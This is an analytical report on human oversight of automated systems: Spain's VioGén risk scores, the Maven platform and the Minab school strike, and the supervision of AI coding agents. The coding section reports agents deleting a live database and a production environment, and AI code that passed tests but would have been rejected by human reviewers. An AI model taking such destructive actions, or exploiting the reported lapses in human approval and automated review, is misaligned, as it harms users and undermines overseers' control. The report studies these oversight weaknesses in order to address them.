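The ministry has not cut the number of officers who review the scores. According to a government reply published by Spain's lower house, the Congreso de los Diputados, the state forces had 2,887 specialist officers in January 2024, up 54% from 2018. Active cases rose 57% over roughly the same period, from about 58,500 to 92,000, so there were about 31 or 32 cases per specialist in both years. These averages hide large differences between places, and the workload may have been too heavy all along.

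Any loss of independent judgement is harder to establish. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on VioGén, told the New York Times that investigations before the system were "based on the experience of the policeman". There was no second opinion. VioGén could have provided one, but the officer who reviews the score also supplies its information. If a frightened woman leaves something out, the score and the officer's judgement will both be wrong for the same reason. Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview, and her neighbours said the police had not questioned them. More than 80% of the women Eticas interviewed described some problem with the questionnaire. The sample is small and came from a survivors' network, but the problems they described would affect both the officer's judgement and the score.

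Officers may have lost some skill in judging risk unaided, as AccComp's accountants lost theirs, and many of those now serving have probably never done it without VioGén. Nobody has compared officers' unaided judgement before and after 2007. The legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal argues that such tools weaken officials' capacity to decide, and calls for a "reserva de humanidad", a part of public decisions kept for people. The argument is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from how often officers agree with VioGén. The officer and the program have relied on the same source since the start, so they were never fully independent, even if no officer has lost skill.

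Judges can act as a check on the police, but they receive the score too. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband had punched and choked her, asked a court near Seville for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing VioGén's score of negligible risk and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the danger properly and protect her. The 2025 rules send judges the answers to each question as well as the score, which makes it easier to see how the score was reached. If those answers are incomplete, a judge who relies on them will repeat the error in the score.

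The ministry deliberately let the program set the minimum level of protection by barring officers from lowering a score. This is easy to defend, since leaving a woman in danger is usually worse than giving her protection she doesn't need. Under the rules, the officer makes the final decision about any protection above that minimum. Nobody decided that officers should nearly always accept the score. If real authority over these decisions has also passed to the program, it happened through habit, workload or trust.

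An officer can change a score on the spot, but the rules make it easier to leave it alone. To raise it, the officer must point to signs of danger that the questionnaire missed. Colleagues must then provide more protection, and if the unit cannot do so, the officer has to report this to superiors. Specialist officers can also change the score at the follow-up assessment. In a case like Hemid's, where a court grants a restraining order to a woman with a low score, the 2025 rules require that follow-up within 15 days of the first assessment. Only the ministry can change the questions or the thresholds.

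A woman can press for a new assessment if she knows her score, but 35% of the women Eticas interviewed had never been told theirs. The 2025 rules require police to explain the score. Luz, from a village in southern Spain, repeatedly received a low rating because she was afraid to tell the police everything, and she knew some of them personally. After she found a lawyer who specialised in such cases, her rating rose to extreme and police began to guard her around the clock.

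## US military targeting in 2025 and 2026: fewer reviewers, more targets

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They did so with the help of a software platform called the Maven Smart System. Over the previous year, the Pentagon had cut most of the staff who advised commanders on avoiding civilian deaths. On the first day of the war, a missile that was almost certainly American hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

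### What Maven does

In 2017, when drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, the Pentagon started Project Maven to bring AI into its operations. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the resulting platform from public demonstrations, Palantir documents and a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

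The platform puts satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with a yellow box. When a user selects one, an algorithm ranks the forces that could strike it, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Language models, Anthropic's Claude when the war began, let staff ask the system questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

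Analysts are responsible for checking the software's labels, and a commander decides whether to strike. Pentagon officials say Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relies on reporting by Bloomberg. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools helped to pick targets but humans gave the approval, as summarised in Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. These statements make clear that humans have formal authority, but their real authority depends on how long an officer spends on each approval and what evidence the officer sees, and the public descriptions cover neither.

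Automated detection influenced an attack as early as October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The commander decided to attack, but might never have known about the vehicle without the software.

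Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in civilian deaths after Maven's introduction would not show that Maven caused it, because the fighting may also have changed. Air Force Times reports that Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

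### Twenty people and two thousand

Supporters of Maven often say that it lets about 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000. The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco's case study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It concerns the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the passage that CSIS quotes, the corps matched the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" from the 2003 Iraq war, which dealt with targets that might soon move or disappear. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

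The comparison is therefore between an exercise and a war. An exercise can test how quickly a team finds and assigns targets, but a mistaken target kills nobody and may have little effect on the result. The two numbers may also cover different groups, since one is the size of a cell and the other seems to include staff who supported a cell from outside.

Much of the labour that Maven saved was also clerical. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said that before such technology, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If that was true of the Iraq cell, its 2,000 people did about as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people using Maven and doing only analysis would therefore spend about a third as much time on it as the cell did, although they would be only a hundredth of its staff.

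The saving reduces fallback capacity, because 20 people could not do by hand what 2,000 had done if a commander switched Maven off, just as the seven terminals at Swanwick could not replace Britain's flight-planning system. The Pentagon had a smaller version of this problem in 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that he could not easily "just turn on a few other models", because connecting a model to classified networks takes a lot of work.

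### A thousand targets in a day

CSIS says the first day's pace was ten times what was possible before Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. That is a stronger claim, because software that suggests targets has more influence than software that helps organise strikes on targets people have already chosen.

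A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. The time available to review each target depends on who reviews them and when the reviewers start.

| Assumption | Review time per target |
|---|---|
| One officer at a time approves every target during the first day | 86 seconds |
| 20 people in two 12-hour shifts divide the targets during the first day | 14 minutes |
| Ten people divide the targets over the previous 30 days, at eight hours a day | 2 hours 24 minutes |
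| One person does the same over the previous 30 days | 14 minutes |

The first row is the most dramatic and probably the least realistic. Central Command reviewed targets before the campaign, according to The Decoder. Planners can study a fixed building for months, but review on the day matters more for vehicles and other moving targets. These targets lose value while someone checks them, which is a reason to check less in Aghion and Tirole's model.

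The last two rows show why the size of a team can matter more than the pace of the first day. Both are calculated as if the team looked at every target and did nothing else, though no source says this was its job. But a command that reduces such a team from ten people to one cuts the available staff time by nine-tenths, however early the work begins.

### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

In August 2021 a US missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives, seven of them children. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a civilian harm mitigation and response plan. About 200 people worked on it, according to ProPublica. They mapped where civilians lived and moved, helped maintain the "no-strike list" of places such as schools and hospitals, and investigated reports of deaths. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023, coordinated the work.

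The centre had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased annual report that The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* describes. Admiral Cooper said that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. ProPublica reports that the command later refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign, so the team's size on the first day of the war is uncertain. The Pentagon also dropped a project to build a shared database of civilian harm.

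Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made "lethality" the department's priority and regarded many restraints on troops as obstacles. Critics of the programme argued that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that further oversight could make commanders hesitate. According to a summary titled *Pentagon concedes it’s reworking how it wants to handle efforts*, the Pentagon said it was reassessing the work and had moved its functions into the regional commands. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a cut from ten people to one at the command that was about to fight Iran. Cooper had told a hearing in 2025 that he would make civilian protection part of his command's culture. Hegseth's office did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

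The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have (quoted in The Intercept, 2026). Officials at the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the inspector general that the cuts increased the risk to their own personnel and missions. These officials had no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of the lost posts.

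While it was losing staff, the centre developed an AI assistant to analyse information about civilians in a war zone. In an Army exercise, the assistant, still a prototype, cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97%. At that speed, one person could produce as many assessments as 33 people without it, which would more than make up for losing nine colleagues out of ten. The figure doesn't measure whether the assessments were right, and an assistant that reads an outdated record will produce an outdated assessment. The centre also used Maven to develop a tool meant to give field commands a fuller picture of nearby civilians, and a current defence official thought it offered better protection.

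Fewer staff also means the military learns less about its mistakes. In May, Cooper said that Central Command knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties after using 13,629 munitions in Iran, and that it could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The monitoring group Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. Some of those reports may be wrong, but a command that cannot check them cannot know how often its targeting fails. Landau made the same point about organisations that remove every source of comparison.

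### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood a few yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once been part of the base. Maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, according to investigations cited by ProPublica. Children were in class when the missile struck on the morning of 28 February.

Independent investigators counted 157 dead in the strike on the Iranian school, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), an article on a UN fact-finding mission's report. The local prosecutor gave a total of 156, and Iranian state media reported 168. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* repeated an early count of at least 175. The figure of 157 is the best sourced, but there is no final official count.

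President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. In May, Cooper acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" it with an American missile. The Pentagon has not released that inquiry, so most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists. The New York Times reported early on that investigators were likely to blame outdated targeting information.

The Los Angeles Times later gave a more detailed explanation, which The Decoder retells. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the military's official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database entry, which still described a military facility. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates.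 Its replacement is years late, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

The UN mission agreed that the building was the intended target, so a stray missile does not explain the deaths. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime, because the failure to verify the target went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to an Associated Press story in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Both responded by attacking the UN Human Rights Council, which had appointed the mission, without offering a different account of how the school became a target.

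Officials have not published a finding on whether AI helped to choose the school. A fixed building with an old military label could have reached the target list without any image recognition. Maven could also have displayed the label, or ranked the building as a priority, without anyone asking how old the information was. The deaths are therefore not yet evidence that people deferred to a machine.

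### Old data or missing reviewers

Human error in old data may be enough to explain the strike. The database was wrong by 2019, about six years before the staff cuts, and several reviews had failed to correct it. The US military had also made comparable mistakes without Maven or the cuts. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew and commanders mistook the building for a Taliban target.

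Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades in which the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. If he is right, the military lost an important backup gradually, and long before Hegseth took office.

Alternatively, the lost staff might have caught the error. Former members of the programme told ProPublica that they would have started months before the war, mapping civilian life and updating the no-strike list. They could plausibly have found the mistake because they would have used information from outside the target database. The database listed the building as military, so anyone who relied on it would have repeated the error, however many people reviewed the target. Checking a public map, which showed a school, would have provided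 an independent check and in this case required no unusual skill.

Some of these witnesses lost their jobs in the cuts and have reason to think well of the programme. But current and former staff told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Yemen and Iran. One defence official doubted that staffing was the main problem and told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined the centre even if it had kept all its staff.

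The two readings are compatible, since old data can put a school on a target list and a reviewer can take it off again. They disagree about whether the cuts changed the outcome. Several records could help to settle this:

- **The target's history.** Computer logs should show whether a planner or the software first proposed the building, who opened its file, and for how long.
- **The vetting decision.** US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. If vetters checked the school against the same database and passed it, more vetters would not have helped. If the command skipped the step because it lacked people, the case against the cuts becomes much stronger.
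- **The no-strike list.** Investigators could establish whether the school was on it, and whether anyone had been updating the entries for Minab before the posts disappeared.

As with Spain's risk scores, a test with planted errors could add to this evidence. The Pentagon could give a team like the 2024 one a set of old target files, some with outdated labels. The set would leave out Minab, because everyone would now recognise it.

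The military has been slow to collect even routine evidence. Within a week of the strike, analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which pointed to US responsibility. Months later, Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that leaders still had not ordered the third stage, a standard review of the intelligence. In October, Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until after the November elections.

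### Two decisions that nobody seems to have weighed together

The Pentagon adopted Maven over nine years, under administrations of both parties. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a permanent programme in a memo of 9 March 2026, nine days after the strike on Minab, and called for "AI-enabled decisionmaking" to be the cornerstone of the military's command strategy. Hegseth's department cut the civilian-harm staff in 2025 for reasons that had little to do with software, and it could have adopted Maven without cutting them.

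However, the effects of the two decisions multiply. Suppose that one target in 200 is a civilian building with an outdated military label, and that a full review team finds 80% of these. Suppose also, generously, that the team is as thorough at ten times the pace. These numbers are invented.

| Targets a day | Mistaken strikes a day with full review | Mistaken strikes a day without it |
|---|---|---|
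| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 |

Cutting the team adds 0.4 mistaken strikes a day at the old pace and four a day at the new one. An official who judged the team by its record in slower campaigns would therefore underestimate its value tenfold, even if Maven introduced no errors of its own.

No available account describes anyone making such a comparison. The centre's annual report mentions both the staff cuts and the rapid spread of Maven, but judging by The Intercept's description, it presents the software mainly as an opportunity to build new tools. The inspector general examined the cuts after the department made them.

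The Pentagon deliberately delegated sorting data and ranking weapons to Maven, but it says it never delegated the decision to strike. If commanders approved some of the first day's targets without the time or information to judge them, real authority passed to whatever had put those targets on the list. The school may have been listed because of an old database entry, with no AI involved.

The analyst who wrote the note in 2019 knew about the change but had no effective way to remove the building from the list. The commander could have removed it or ordered vetting, but apparently did not know there was a reason to. Whoever launched the missile probably had the least chance of discovering the mistake, and blaming that person would create another moral crumple zone.

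Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the platform, The Yeshiva World reports. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets and added more public information, which could supply the independent check that was missing in Minab. Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an analyst has to notice each warning and have time to follow it up.

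## Coding agents: when code arrives faster than people can review it

In many software companies, as in US military targeting, proposals awaiting approval have increased faster than the time people have to review them. Coding agents, AI systems that can edit files, run commands and test their own work, caused this increase in software. Bad code usually does far less harm than a bad strike, and a company can often undo the change. But software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so there is unusually good evidence about how engineers supervise them.

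### From a request to running software

A programmer describes a task in ordinary language. The agent reads the relevant code and may propose a plan, which the programmer can change or reject. It then edits files and runs commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each edit or command unless the user had chosen otherwise. The agent runs automated tests, fixes what fails and tests again, and the programmer can interrupt it at any time. The finished work goes into a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague normally reads before someone merges them into the company's shared code. The company then deploys the new version, or puts it into use. If something goes wrong, engineers can usually restore the old version, but this does not bring back deleted data.

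Skipping these stopping points saves time but can cause serious damage. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let an agent handle changes to a website from start to finish. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent treated the live site as safe to delete and erased years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon support and wrote that he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

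AI now writes most of the new code at some leading AI companies. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google put its figure at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and said that engineers approve the code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the industry-wide share. There is no comparable company-wide figure for OpenAI, but Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026) reports that some engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic say they no longer write any code themselves.

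These percentages measure who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do. But when agents write the code, companies lose a backup that procedures rarely mention. With human-written code, at least two people normally understood each change, the author and the reviewer. Now the programmer who requested a change may only skim it, and the colleague who reads the pull request may be the first person to try to understand it. The company's records look the same either way, with one request and one approval.

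### Automatic approval and interruptions

People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but in early January the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes.

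One interpretation is that people are supervising agents less. The Decoder stressed that experienced users give agents much more freedom without intervening much more often. These users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

Anthropic thinks people are instead supervising in a different way. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and step in. On this view, supervisors do not need to approve each step, but they do need to be able to intervene when it matters. Staff interventions also fell as Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so part of the fall may reflect justified trust.

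The interruption figures give this second interpretation only modest support, because people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. An interruption shows that the user was present, but not necessarily that they had spotted a mistake. The comparison is also between newer and older accounts, and people who use an agent for 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

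### Approving one action at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People seem to think more carefully about a plan, which comes once and covers the whole task, than about the many small requests that follow.

Like Spanish officers' agreement with risk scores, the 97% figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. Anthropic also ran a test with planted errors. It hired 1,053 testers for what they knew was a coding study, but didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage.

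| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automated check | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either of the two | 943 (89.6%) |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that testers stopped only six commands that the automated check allowed. Adding one of these testers to the automated check would therefore have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point. Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

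The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own data would probably do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since users get more done when the agent stops less often. Its figures from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and an AI model graded the harm.

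On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. People who had already chosen a different default kept it unless they agreed to switch. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By the time of the change, many users had stopped reviewing each action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had set up standing rules that in practice let the agent run almost anything. The automated check ignores these broad rules and reviews the actions they would have let through.

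Nobody has published a similar planted-error test of people who let an agent run and watch it. The experiment shows that step-by-step approval can be a very weak safeguard, but it doesn't show that watching works better. To test this, experimenters could insert a harmful action into a long run and record whether the user interrupts before the action takes effect.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

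Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi make a more pessimistic argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They point out that a person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while supervising it, and that the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. They argue that users respond by taking shortcuts and their skills fade from disuse, so overseeing an agent makes people worse at overseeing it.

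There is fairly direct evidence that developers take shortcuts when supervising coding agents. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for lasting damage is mostly indirect. It includes research on other kinds of automation, an experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of finding supervision dull. The conclusion that supervising agents erodes the abilities it requires is an inference, though a reasonable one given the skill erosion at AccComp. Confirming it would require testing the same developers before and after months of supervising agents.

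The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports part of the argument, since it shows attention declining within a session. It may not show skill declining, because a break might restore attention. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked through fastest.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop, though they do not show it happening. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that a system did well, and may use it in training. If tired users approve confident, simplified plans without reading them, training could favour such plans, which are harder to judge.

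One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise in the middle of a long task. This reply is sound but incomplete, because users who reject 39% of plans have already adapted in one way, by concentrating their attention on the decision that shapes the rest of the work. The paper recommends a similar approach, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all of it for review. It also recommends that the supervisor be someone who does not benefit from approving the output. Pull requests traditionally provided this separation, but the person answering permission requests usually wants the task finished.

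### Longer queues and more comments

The best available measurements of code review come from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, the economists could compare those that already had the tools with those that did not yet. Agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but review took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. As a result, the firms' software output did not increase as much as their coding productivity.

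On average, reviewers at these firms held code back more than before, which is evidence against the idea that they approve everything because they are overwhelmed. There may still be exceptions to these averages. Longer reviews may also include days when a change waited in a queue, and more comments may reflect worse code as well as closer reading.

At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours of a 40-hour week reviewing code. At the same pace per line, reviewing eight times as much would take 32 hours. If the engineer can't spend that long, each line gets less attention or a machine does some of the reviewing. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but the extra lines still add to reviewers' work. The company expects human review to become the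 bottleneck in AI development if people cannot keep up.

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations used AI agents to review code that the same agents had written, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, notes that CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The answers also reflect respondents' impressions, so they are less reliable than the event records.

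Evidence on defects is less settled. In December 2025 CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests and counted about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written code as in human-written code. The models have improved since then, and many of Anthropic's staff considered Claude's code roughly equal to human code by mid-2026. Even at equal quality, eight times as much code would contain about eight times as many defects for reviewers to find. Reviewers also cannot rely on tests alone. Nolan cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a prominent industry test.

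### Amazon's outages

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had a series of failures, which press reports linked to AI. An earlier failure had affected the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

| Date | Effect | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | An AWS tool for tracking costs was down for 13 hours | Engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes, and it deleted and rebuilt the tool's environment |
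| 2 March 2026 | Wrong delivery times; about 120,000 lost orders | Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed |
| 5 March 2026 | Customers could not check out for nearly six hours; 6.3 million lost orders | Someone deployed a change without the formal approval process |

The account of the December failure comes from the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. NDTV relayed figures for the March failures that Business Insider had taken from internal documents. A briefing note for a meeting on 10 March described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

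Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the recent shopping-site incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread too far. For the December failure, GeekWire quotes the company blaming a misconfigured access role, which could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual action.

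Even on Amazon's account, the case shows how a person can act on old information passed on by a machine, as may have happened at Minab. A second engineer would have caught the mistake only by checking something other than the same wiki. The much larger outage on 5 March happened, according to the internal documents, because someone deployed a change without using the company's approval process. Roytburg includes it among failures linked to Amazon's AI tools, but does not say how AI contributed.

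The reports also conflict over how Amazon responded. According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that it has no such requirement and denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Business Insider described a 90-day programme, covering about 335 critical systems, that required two people to review each change. Both accounts could be accurate if the two-person rule applied to all changes to those systems, whether or not AI was involved. Treadwell called the measures "controlled friction", so the company was deliberately restoring some of the delay its tools had removed.

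It is unclear whether layoffs contributed to the outages. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly in middle management, and another 16,000 in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units had to deal with more urgent incidents each day because of the cuts, but Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the rise in outages. The published accounts do not show how many of the laid-off staff reviewed code, or whether the teams behind the March failures had lost anyone. Amazon has the data to help settle the question by comparing incident rates in teams that lost reviewers with rates in teams that did not.

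### Where future reviewers come from

Senior engineers learned to review code partly by writing it for years in junior jobs. If companies hire fewer beginners, in ten years they may struggle to replace today's reviewers, and they could not fix the shortage quickly.

Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it saw no discernible fall in total headcount. In Canada, a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak job market could therefore explain part of the pattern. These studies cover many occupations,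 so they are weak evidence of how many code reviewers any company will have in future.

Even a company that keeps hiring could end up with too few capable reviewers if its beginners mainly pass on an agent's work. In a July 2025 survey that Nolan cites, nearly 30% of senior developers said fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved, compared with 17% of juniors. Juniors may have had simpler tasks, or they may have missed problems that seniors would have fixed. An engineer in London told the magazine that companies were giving senior engineers' work to cheaper staff with AI, and expensive staff then had to repair it.

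The loss would matter less if machines became better reviewers than people. A company that expects this might sensibly train fewer reviewers, as surgeons gave up older techniques that newer ones had replaced. But it would be deciding this years before it could know whether machines could do the whole job.

### AI reviewing AI

Automated reviewers can be useful. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real software.

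An automated reviewer is less useful if it resembles the author. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why, using a standard result from software reliability. The probability that a flaw gets past both author and reviewer is

average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance.

The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to miss flaws in the same situations where the author tends to make them. A positive covariance makes the pair less reliable than their separate records suggest. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 900 of every 1,000 tasks are ordinary and 100 are hard, and the author makes mistakes in 2% of the ordinary tasks and 30% of the hard ones.

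| Per 1,000 tasks | Ordinary tasks | Hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws the author introduces | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Missed by a similar reviewer (10% of flaws in ordinary tasks, 70% in hard ones) | 1.8 | 21 | 22.8 |
| Missed by a different kind of reviewer (16% in both) | 2.9 | 4.8 | 7.7 |

If a tester planted flaws evenly across all the tasks, both reviewers would miss 16% of them and appear equally good. But on the author's real mistakes, the similar reviewer misses three times as many as the other. This is a partial form of common-mode failure, and an organisation can detect it by comparing a reviewer's miss rates for the author's flaws and for flaws from other sources.

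People's errors overlap too. In a classic experiment, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. Ghanem cites two 2026 preprints that repeated the experiment with coding agents and found many shared failures, as well as a study suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Using a reviewer from a different vendor helps only partly, because vendors train on much of the same public code. Nobody has measured the overlap across writing, defending and attacking software together, so Ghanem treats the broader claim as a hypothesis.

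This affects how to read Anthropic's figures. Its look back at past incidents tested Claude on mistakes the company attributes to its engineers, and the permission experiment used dangerous commands the experimenters had planted. Neither result shows how well Claude catches errors in code that Claude wrote, which is now most of the company's code.

### Proofs as an independent check

Formal verification avoids much of this problem. Someone states a property precisely, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own area", and a person or an AI system writes a mathematical proof that the code has it. A separate program, the proof checker, then tests every step against fixed logical rules and rejects any that does not follow. The result doesn't depend on how confident the proof sounds or how tired a reader is, and the checker doesn't share a language model's blind spots.

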